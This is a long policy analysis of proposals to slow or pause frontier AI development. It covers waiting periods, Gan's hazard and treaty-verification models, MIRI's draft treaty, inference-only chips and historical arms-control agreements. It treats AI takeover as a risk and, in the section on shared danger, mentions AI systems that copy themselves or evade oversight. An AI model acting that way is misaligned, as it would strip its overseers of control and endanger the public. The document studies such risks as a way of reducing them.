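Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a similar proposal and suggests that the developer file a hash of the model's weights with an auditor to establish when the wait begins. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

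To pace the wider frontier, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. He supports giving governments the power to block models but expects the judgments to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is so weak (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Apollo, for example, could not reach a verdict on Astra.

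Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was not possible. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei also doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included China, though his concern about authoritarian states would not rule one out.

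### The case for stronger restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues more generally in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will fail. He concludes that someone who accepts that this could happen but rejects any significant restraint has no plan for those cases.

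Carlsmith mainly wants governments to have the option of slowing down, and he calls creating that option "building the brakes". In a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies similarly asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask it to slow development yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the letter.

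Others want to slow down now. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, while Amodei hopes for large gains from one or two years.

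Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power or help authoritarian governments, and he accepts that the harms of restraint might sometimes outweigh the benefits even when substantial alignment risk remains. He also warns that shutting down all AI development could block the alignment research it was supposed to make time for.

### Gan's hazard equation

The economist Li Gan offers a way to calculate what extra time might achieve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the danger at any moment as

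λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as loss of control would occur if it has not happened yet. F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 (AI that can automate the software engineering behind AI research) to 1 (AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything). h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises. k(F) is the danger of each unit of added capability, which arises because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion.

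In this equation, slowing down does not by itself reduce danger. If a developer advances at half the speed, k(F)Ḟ is half as large but lasts twice as long, so its total is the same. The danger from models already in use also lasts twice as long, so its total doubles. A slowdown helps only if S grows enough in the meantime to outweigh this increase.

In Gan's calibration, S grows by 0.086 a month when a developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research. A year of this adds 1.03 to S, which lowers all later danger by 64% (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36). At full speed, moving from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developer halts for a year before following the same path, the chance falls to 40%.

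But Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, chose the rate of learning to produce that 40%. The AI Futures Project had judged that a system of risk limits enforced by outside assessors would cut the chance from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this system as equivalent to a year's pause and calculates how fast safety knowledge would have to grow to match that estimate. The 0.36 therefore restates the forecasters' judgment and is not evidence that a year of safety research would work that well. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much such research reduces the hazard.

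The 18-month and 75% figures come from the same forecasters. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that at full speed models in use and advances in capability contribute equally to the danger, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale. The developer moves through that half in the last three months.

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, his formula gives a 57% chance of catastrophe after the one-year halt. If it is a tenth as productive, the chance is 72%. If researchers learn nothing, the chance is 76%, slightly higher than without the halt, because the existing model remains dangerous during the halt.

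Researchers might also learn a lot about current models that doesn't apply to stronger ones. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability-research compute to safety. If all the knowledge carries over, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. If half of it becomes useless by the top of the scale, the pause lowers the chance by 44 points. When Gan also assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to the ninth month. Amodei's comparison with bacteria could therefore support saving some of the delay for later models, although a developer that waits too long will reach the most dangerous stage before it stops.

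### Why a six-week delay might gain only two or three days

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

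The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Staff can use existing models to improve algorithms during the six weeks, so the run can start with better methods. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would hypothetically have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would delay progress by about two and a half days.

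A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each delay slows work on the next one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasters' model and conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain a year or two. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

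The table applies Gan's rate of learning to these delays, on the assumption that everything researchers learn remains useful. It leaves out the danger from existing models during the delay.

| Measure | Delay | Cut in later danger at Gan's rate of learning | At half that rate | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.7% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | 8% | 4% | 0.8% |
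| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 26–35% | 14–19% | 3–4% |
| Amodei's extra year | 1 year | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| Two extra years | 2 years | 87% | 64% | 19% |

Anthropic's decision may do more good than the first row suggests, because the reassigned employees could speed up learning. But Gan assumes sharply diminishing returns from extra compute, so a developer that spent all its compute on safety, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

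Waiting periods may also slow progress at the wrong time. Gan modelled a much longer lag, in which developers could use only models at least 21 months old for capability research. The lag slowed progress most near the end, when the models in use were most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, the lag raised the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. Moving compute into safety research early reduced the danger more consistently across Gan's scenarios.

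### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a halt

Chip factories keep working during a halt, and algorithms keep improving unless governments restrict research. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell tenfold, as Ho estimates for recent progress, developers could restart with the equivalent of 40 times the compute they had before. That figure is probably too high, since researchers seem to need large training runs to develop the biggest advances, but a much smaller increase would still allow a jump in capabilities.

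Gan finds that the jump can reduce risk. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing about safety, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance. These results assume that each unit of capability gained is no more dangerous when progress is fast. That seems optimistic, because people need time to notice a problem and respond. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

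Governments could limit the jump by keeping some restrictions after the halt. In Gan's scenario, a developer that had stopped for a year could return to its original pace with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research or customers. Accumulated ideas are harder to restrict than compute. In annawang's version of the waiting period, developers may keep training a model while they wait to use it, because stopping the training would let unused algorithmic improvements build up. Christiano's pause on algorithmic progress would restrict the ideas themselves, but it would depend on the research monitoring that Scher finds very difficult.

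### Less careful developers

A developer can slow down alone without falling behind until its lead runs out. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. In Gan's calibration, a country six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped. Its progress slows as it catches up because it initially gets 81% of that progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy over time. The one-year figure is another of the forecasters' judgments, which Gan fitted the model to match. By these estimates, the United States acting alone could gain Amodei's one year at best, but not two, and far less than Lifland's many years.

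The rival may also cause the catastrophe. Gan estimates that if the leader paused alone for a year and continued safety research, the chance of catastrophe across both countries would fall from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the danger in both countries ends when the first one reaches the top of the scale. If the danger in the follower country continues until it gets there too, the chance is 79% even after both countries pause for two years.

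Poor security could shorten the leader's advantage further. Christiano worries that if a company builds a very powerful model and delays its release, someone may steal the model or the techniques behind it, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to set up restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal.

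### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People can keep using existing AI during a slowdown, but they have to wait for discoveries that need better models.

Gan estimates what customers would lose under policies that combine early safety research with a limit on the monthly hazard. Under the policy with the smallest loss, customers would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. A more cautious policy would lower that chance to 2%, but customers would lose 13% of the value and receive no services for the first 30 months. These estimates don't include the lives that earlier medical advances might have saved.

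Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that the government should prepare now for a possible slowdown, with policies that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated. How much delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk at full speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of that risk of 5–10%, far below 75%. The year's halt that cuts a 75% risk to 40% would cut a 5% risk only to about 2%, and patients would wait just as long for new treatments.

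## What would a lasting pause require, and how long could it hold?

In Gan's calibration, a country that pauses alone has about a year before its rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months, and that a pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. A longer halt therefore needs both powers and, in time, nearly all other countries. MIRI's draft is one of three published designs for such a halt. All three leave existing models in use, but they differ in what they restrict and how they end.

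### Three designs

MIRI's draft is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit supports the ban on large runs. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so small runs that need approval would be easy to miss.

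The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, though Scher's later work shows how hard that would be to check. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and both could use their own intelligence services to verify it. The halt has no end date and would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher defends this length in a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by arguing that alignment may need a lot of time and that some rival plans gain only a couple of months. MIRI accepts that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

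In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, stop frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Gan, during the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks.

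In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus. For about ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece in Mint by three of the researchers, adds that countries could jointly run "scientific preserves" where training-capable chips remained available for declared research.

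| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Frontier development beyond top human experts, from 2035 | Training of new frontier models and production of chips that can do it |
| Allows | Existing models and smaller training runs | Existing models and training in audited clusters | Approved models on inference-only chips, and declared research in preserves |
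| Inspects | Chip production, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, researchers | Declared compute, data centres, research | Chip production and the existing stock |
| Answer to a breach | Sanctions, export controls and, if needed, disruption of the project | Renewed development, in Gan's analysis | Loss of future cooperation |
| End | When superintelligence can be built safely | 2040 | After about ten years |

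Plan A stops late, and in Gan's model, research at the top of the capability scale is ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute. Someone who broke a pause in 2035 would therefore probably advance much faster than someone who broke one today. To address this, a LessWrong post, *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, proposes that negotiators choose the stopping point by estimating how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The 2015 Iran deal similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post recommends two to three years, so that a bad estimate would still leave about one. It also proposes destroying the weights of GPT-6 and some Claude models, based on the belief that AI is already only one or two years from fully improving itself, though open-weight models would remain available.

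Barnett permits inference on existing systems because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. If developers did create a catastrophically dangerous system, he writes, inspectors would have to monitor inference too. OpenAI has since rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, which weakens his assumption. More inference can also substitute for training to some degree, as Ansari argues, so people could still do more with the permitted models during a pause that lets inference capacity grow.

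### Can manufacturers build a chip that can't train?

Training needs operations that inference does not, because the chip must also calculate how to change every weight and store the new values. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict those operations, and might run only models that had passed safety standards.

At least one product comes close, a chip called the HC1 from the start-up Taalas. Taalas permanently etched the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into the chip's circuitry, so nobody can use it to train a different model. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 card draws about 200 watts and, by the company's own measurements, produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to the reference list of *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

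Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips, working together fast enough to be useful. That may be feasible, but the HC1 doesn't show that it is. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. An owner could use them to correct a fault or remove a safeguard, so an inspector might need to approve adapters as well as models.

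A chip that could run many different models would be more useful to its owner but harder to restrict. Scher and Thiergart rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. They warned that people could probably use some of today's specialised inference chips for training fairly easily, so new chips would have to be deliberately designed to perform poorly at training.

Current inference hardware makes this harder. A model processes a prompt all at once, which takes a lot of parallel arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes systems from Nvidia and AMD that use specialised chips for writing but process prompts on general-purpose GPUs, which can also train models. Replacing those GPUs would require a chip that processes long prompts quickly but is nearly useless for training,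 which is hard to design because the two tasks use much of the same arithmetic.

A pause would at least create a market for chips like the HC1. The op-ed in Mint points out that hardwiring a model makes little commercial sense while developers keep replacing their models. It also warns that the owners of the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. If researchers discovered five years into the pause that an approved model was dangerously misaligned, and an adapter couldn't fix it, governments would have to switch off or replace every chip containing it.

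### Retiring the old chips

Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Fithian expects governments to find most of them because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. That method works for honest companies, but the smuggling cases show that records can lead to a buyer who doesn't exist or won't cooperate. The op-ed concedes that the pause might not last without a complete enough census.

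If compute has been doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, factories working at their latest rate could make enough new chips to replace the whole existing stock in about nine months. Designing those chips and setting up production first would probably take longer, and inspectors would have to watch the old chips until they were replaced.

Governments do not yet have a dependable way to check that existing chips run only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* set minimum standards for such checks and reported no known prototype that met them. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, Plan A nevertheless starts with these checks and adds verified training later. Lui supports research on inference-only verification but thinks it would be a mistake to focus most technical and political effort on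 it.

Human inspectors could cover part of the gap. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology and would make it hard for a known laboratory to continue training, but it would do nothing about laboratories the inspectors don't know about. It would also require far more access than OpenAI has given the evaluators it chose itself.

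Fithian responds to worries about hidden chips by arguing that a violation would have to be huge. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise as other work. This is convincing for the first year or two of a pause. Over ten years, however, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do twice as much computing as 100,000 H100s do in six months. Even at Gundlach's low estimate of efficiency gains, a given capability would by then need only about a hundredth of the compute. A cheat would have to surpass Astra to advance the frontier, but a site of that size might do so before the pause ended. The op-ed acknowledges this problem and makes the ten-year figure conditional on how fast training efficiency improves.

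Control of the supply chain may not last ten years either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* projects that foreign chip factories and better methods for training across scattered sites could erode that control by about 2032, or by 2036 on more optimistic assumptions. A ten-year pause that began in 2027 would run until 2037, past both dates, and Plan A's pause would begin only a year before the later date. If China joined willingly, other countries would rely less on denying it equipment, but inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

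### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan asks how long a pause between two rivals could last if each might cheat. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, but the follower may secretly restart its programme. The six-month gap is realistic, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States.

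The response window is the time the leader has to act before that breach becomes decisive. Gan measures it by how long the follower needs to catch the halted leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month with ideas the leader already had, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Gan's δ is about 10.6% a month.

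The visible gap, *G*, stays the same during the pause, but *a* increases because factories keep making chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so *a* doubles every year. With Gan's inputs, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 14.8 months for a follower that cheats from the first day and 6.3 months for one that starts cheating after two years. His full model also lets compute grow while the follower is catching up, which shortens these times to 12 and 5.74 months.

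The other half of the analysis concerns what each government wants. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the outcome a value of 4, which the two countries expect to share equally if they race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the same arithmetic gives the other payoffs.

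| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Without monitoring, both advance and end up with 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the countries pay for monitoring that turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the leader finds out in time, it restarts and the follower gets 1.0. Otherwise the follower gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying once

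mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m has to be only about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. The highest rate they will both accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives a minimum window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause is worth. In the example, the window falls below this minimum at month 18.9.

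Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it, and it complies only because cheating is no better on average. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, at the start they would have only about a 49% chance of detecting a breach in time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would need six times the minimum monitoring, which would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. And if each country expects the other to cheat, both still race, so even a workable agreement might not come about.

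Gan varies the inputs to find out what matters most.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
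| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Verified safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan calculates that if the follower matched the leader's safety work throughout a 36-month pause, the risk would fall by 32%. Applying this cut to the 10% risk in his game makes cooperation worth more, so it can survive with a window of 5.44 months. Halving the monitoring cost helps even more. By month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, a cheat would have too little time left to catch up before the scheduled restart.

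### How much the example proves

Gan acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the values of 1 and 4, so the month in which cooperation fails is an illustration, not a forecast for any treaty. The result changes drastically when he replaces the game's chances of catastrophe with those from his simulations. If a race carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather tolerate a cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk, governments gain less by pausing and will spend less on monitoring, so the agreement can hold only through month 0.1.

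The example also assumes that passing the frozen leader is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example to its military.

Two of the physical inputs deserve more doubt than they get. One is the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader's ideas, which is set at 81%. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely, about twice the actual gap. That estimate and the 81% measure different things, but without copying, a country whose own research contributed less than a fifth of its progress would probably fall further behind than that. If copying accounts for only 41% of the follower's progress,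 the window starts at 7.6 months and cooperation fails after two and a half months.

The other is the size of the secret effort, since Gan assumes that the cheating country restarts its whole national programme. Inspectors who had counted most of the country's chips would notice this, so a real cheat would have to use hidden ones. If it used 1% of its chips, its research would run at a tenth of the speed, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of almost three years. For China, 1% would be around 20,000 H100-equivalents. The formula may be inaccurate here, because it assumes the hidden programme copies the leader's ideas at the usual rate, and copying takes chips too. The result still suggests that a good chip census could do more for an agreement than any other item on Gan's list.

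### Freezing the supply of chips

Gan's window shrinks because compute grows. If chip production stopped when the pause began, a would not rise, and under the simple formula the window would stay at about 14.8 months for as long as the freeze lasted. Freezing production a year into the pause would hold the window at about 10 months. Freezing it after two years would be too late, because the window would already have shrunk to about 6.3 months, below the critical 6.89.

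The supply chain makes such a freeze comparatively easy to check. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that inspectors would have to watch only a few suppliers and could let the same factories keep making phone chips. Retiring half of the follower's existing chips would lengthen the window by nearly another three months, by the same formula.

Better algorithms would make the window shrink again, even with no new chips. If training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, and this helped a cheat as much as extra chips would, the window would shrink at about two-thirds of its original pace. This is the best argument for the research limits in MIRI's draft, which go further than the chip controls at the centre of the hardwired pause. Inference-only chips might contribute too, since existing models running on them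 could look for new methods, though a hidden cluster would still have to do the training.

A freeze would also reduce the sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause, which critics feared in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts. When a hardwired pause expired, companies would have few chips capable of training and would have to wait for new ones. MIRI's draft lets factories keep supplying monitored data centres, so a large stock of chips would be ready for training whenever the halt ended or broke down.

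### Answering a breach

The response window opens when the cheating starts, which may be months before anyone notices. For the leader to keep its lead,

time to detect + time to respond < time to catch up.

At month 18 of Gan's example, the window is 7.1 months. If inspectors need four months to find a secret programme, governments have about three months left to agree that the evidence is sound, choose a response and carry it out.

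There is easily enough time to demand an inspection. The demand stops nothing by itself, but the other side can learn a good deal from a refusal. Having inspectors already working in the building could avoid weeks of argument about access. A treaty could help by setting a deadline of days, since a state with something to hide would want to negotiate terms.

Sanctions are likely to be too slow. The Megaspeed investigation took about two years to lead to a blacklisting, far longer than any of Gan's windows. Governments could agree on automatic penalties in advance, which might deter a breach. But if a secret training run had already started, the penalties would hurt the country's economy without disabling the chips.

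Cutting off the supply of new chips is faster because few companies make them, but a cheater can still use the chips it already has. In the simple formula, even an immediate cut-off at month 18 would add only about a month to the window.

Switching off the chips would be the most suitable option, if it were possible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a circuit that stops a chip from working unless it regularly receives a new, digitally signed licence. One of its calculations assumes two licences a day, so a chip would stop within about 12 hours if the licensing authority refused to renew. Existing chips, which would presumably make up any hidden stock, lack the circuit. An off-switch would therefore be most useful if a government openly seized its declared data centres for training. Whoever held the signing key could shut down the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of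 AI Compute* predicts that countries will reject any design that gives this power to a single state, and a country whose hospitals and banks depended on AI would have good reason to reject it.

MIRI's draft allows a coalition to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. The coalition could act within the window once it had found the site. This threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the other side might well hesitate until the window had closed.

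The remaining response is the one in Gan's game, resuming development. It requires no access to the cheating country's territory, and it could begin quickly if the chips, staff and plans are ready. Speed matters because each month of preparation brings forward the end of cooperation by about four months. But resuming development punishes the breach by giving up the pause, and it returns both countries to a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe in the game.

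The hardwired pause would make this response much slower. Once governments have retired their training-capable chips, a country that discovers a breach cannot resume training until factories have made new ones. If the window is 14.8 months and deterrence requires 6.89 months, the factories would have about eight months to deliver. A cheater that had hidden old chips would have a head start throughout. Keeping a sealed reserve of training-capable chips on each side would solve this problem, but either side could use its reserve to cheat.

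The proposal's op-ed argues that the two countries would have reason not to cheat because they would keep dealing with each other, and future losses from a broken agreement could outweigh the immediate gain. This works for small breaches, such as a late declaration or an unregistered cluster, which leave the other country able to retaliate. Gan assumes that after a successful breakout there would be no later chance to punish anyone. If he is right, a serious breach has to be caught the first time. He suggests tightening the response deadline as the pause goes on or scheduling the restart earlier.

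## Would rival states agree to a pause and keep to it?

Governments would have to want a pause and keep wanting it once its drawbacks became clear. Koonin thinks they would not, for two political reasons that don't depend on the technical problems of verification.

Koonin's argument from self-interest is that states comply with agreements when they give up little by doing so and defect when they would give up a lot. His main example is climate policy. Cutting emissions costs particular industries money straight away, while the benefits come later and also reach countries that did nothing. He argues that states would give up more by holding back on AI, because it helps with intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. A country that kept its promise while a rival cheated would lose power as well as income. He also expects the burden to be uneven, because anyone can see whether an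 open society is complying, while a secretive authoritarian state could in effect choose whether to comply.

Koonin's other argument is about domestic politics. Most voters would lose nothing they would notice if their country gave up nuclear weapons, but AI already helps doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers. He expects these groups to be too large and too vocal for any government to hold back development indefinitely. He accepts that many Americans are angry about AI, but thinks they mostly object to how companies use it and how much energy it needs, and care less about whether the United States should lead in developing it.

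Koonin acknowledges that the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, recommends a very different approach. Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear brinkmanship to argue for a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

### Does a shared danger change the calculation?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only if each side can be confident the other is restrained too. But Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries need to agree only on avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself or evade oversight.

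She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, specified development steps would slow or stop before the dangerous ability arrived. Someone would have to measure these signs inside a rival's companies, and the two governments could easily disagree about what they saw. Her list also includes a sudden rise in computing, which would be easier to check.

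Gan's example game gives a rough idea of how much danger it would take to change a government's mind. In the game, a country that advances while its rival pauses has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and gets a payoff of 3.2. If both pause, each gets 2.5. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone, the payoff from cheating is

5(1 − p) − 0.8,

which drops below 2.5 once *p* exceeds 34%. Above that level, a government that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too, even if nobody is checking. Below it, the government has to fear getting caught.

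The 34% figure depends on a value Gan invented for control over the outcome, but it shows that the argument from shared danger works only if governments believe the danger is high enough. A government that accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% would have a selfish reason to keep to a pause, while one that accepted the typical AI researcher's 5–10% might still cheat. Even above 34%, a government that expects its rival to race may prefer to race too, so the two would still need some way to reassure each other.

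An AI agreement could also start with few parties, mainly the two countries with most of the leading developers and the few that control the supply of chips. Climate negotiators have to satisfy nearly 200 governments. Koonin also warns that an AI company could respond to strict supervision by moving abroad, but it would still need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model there. Other countries would have to join eventually, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes.

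Supporters of a pause can answer much of the argument about benefits by noting that existing models would stay in use, so a hospital that reads scans with AI would have little reason to lobby against one. Patients whom better models might have helped are a weak lobby because they don't yet know who they are. The strongest opposition would probably come from companies and investors who have paid for data centres expecting better models. Even they are divided. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said they shared his concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

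### What earlier agreements banned

History offers both sides some support. The table covers agreements between rival states, environmental treaties and pauses that scientists or their funders imposed.

| Agreement | What it banned or limited | How anyone checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Each side's own instruments | Almost three years |
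| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own instruments | Still in force, and the three original parties have kept to it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide defences against missiles | Satellites | 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, plus inspections for the first 13 years | 31 years, until the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
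| New START, 2010 | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades |
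| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, trade controls and measurements of the air | Still in force, with about 99% of the chemicals phased out |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Greenhouse gas emissions above set targets, for industrialised countries | National reports that experts reviewed | The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew |
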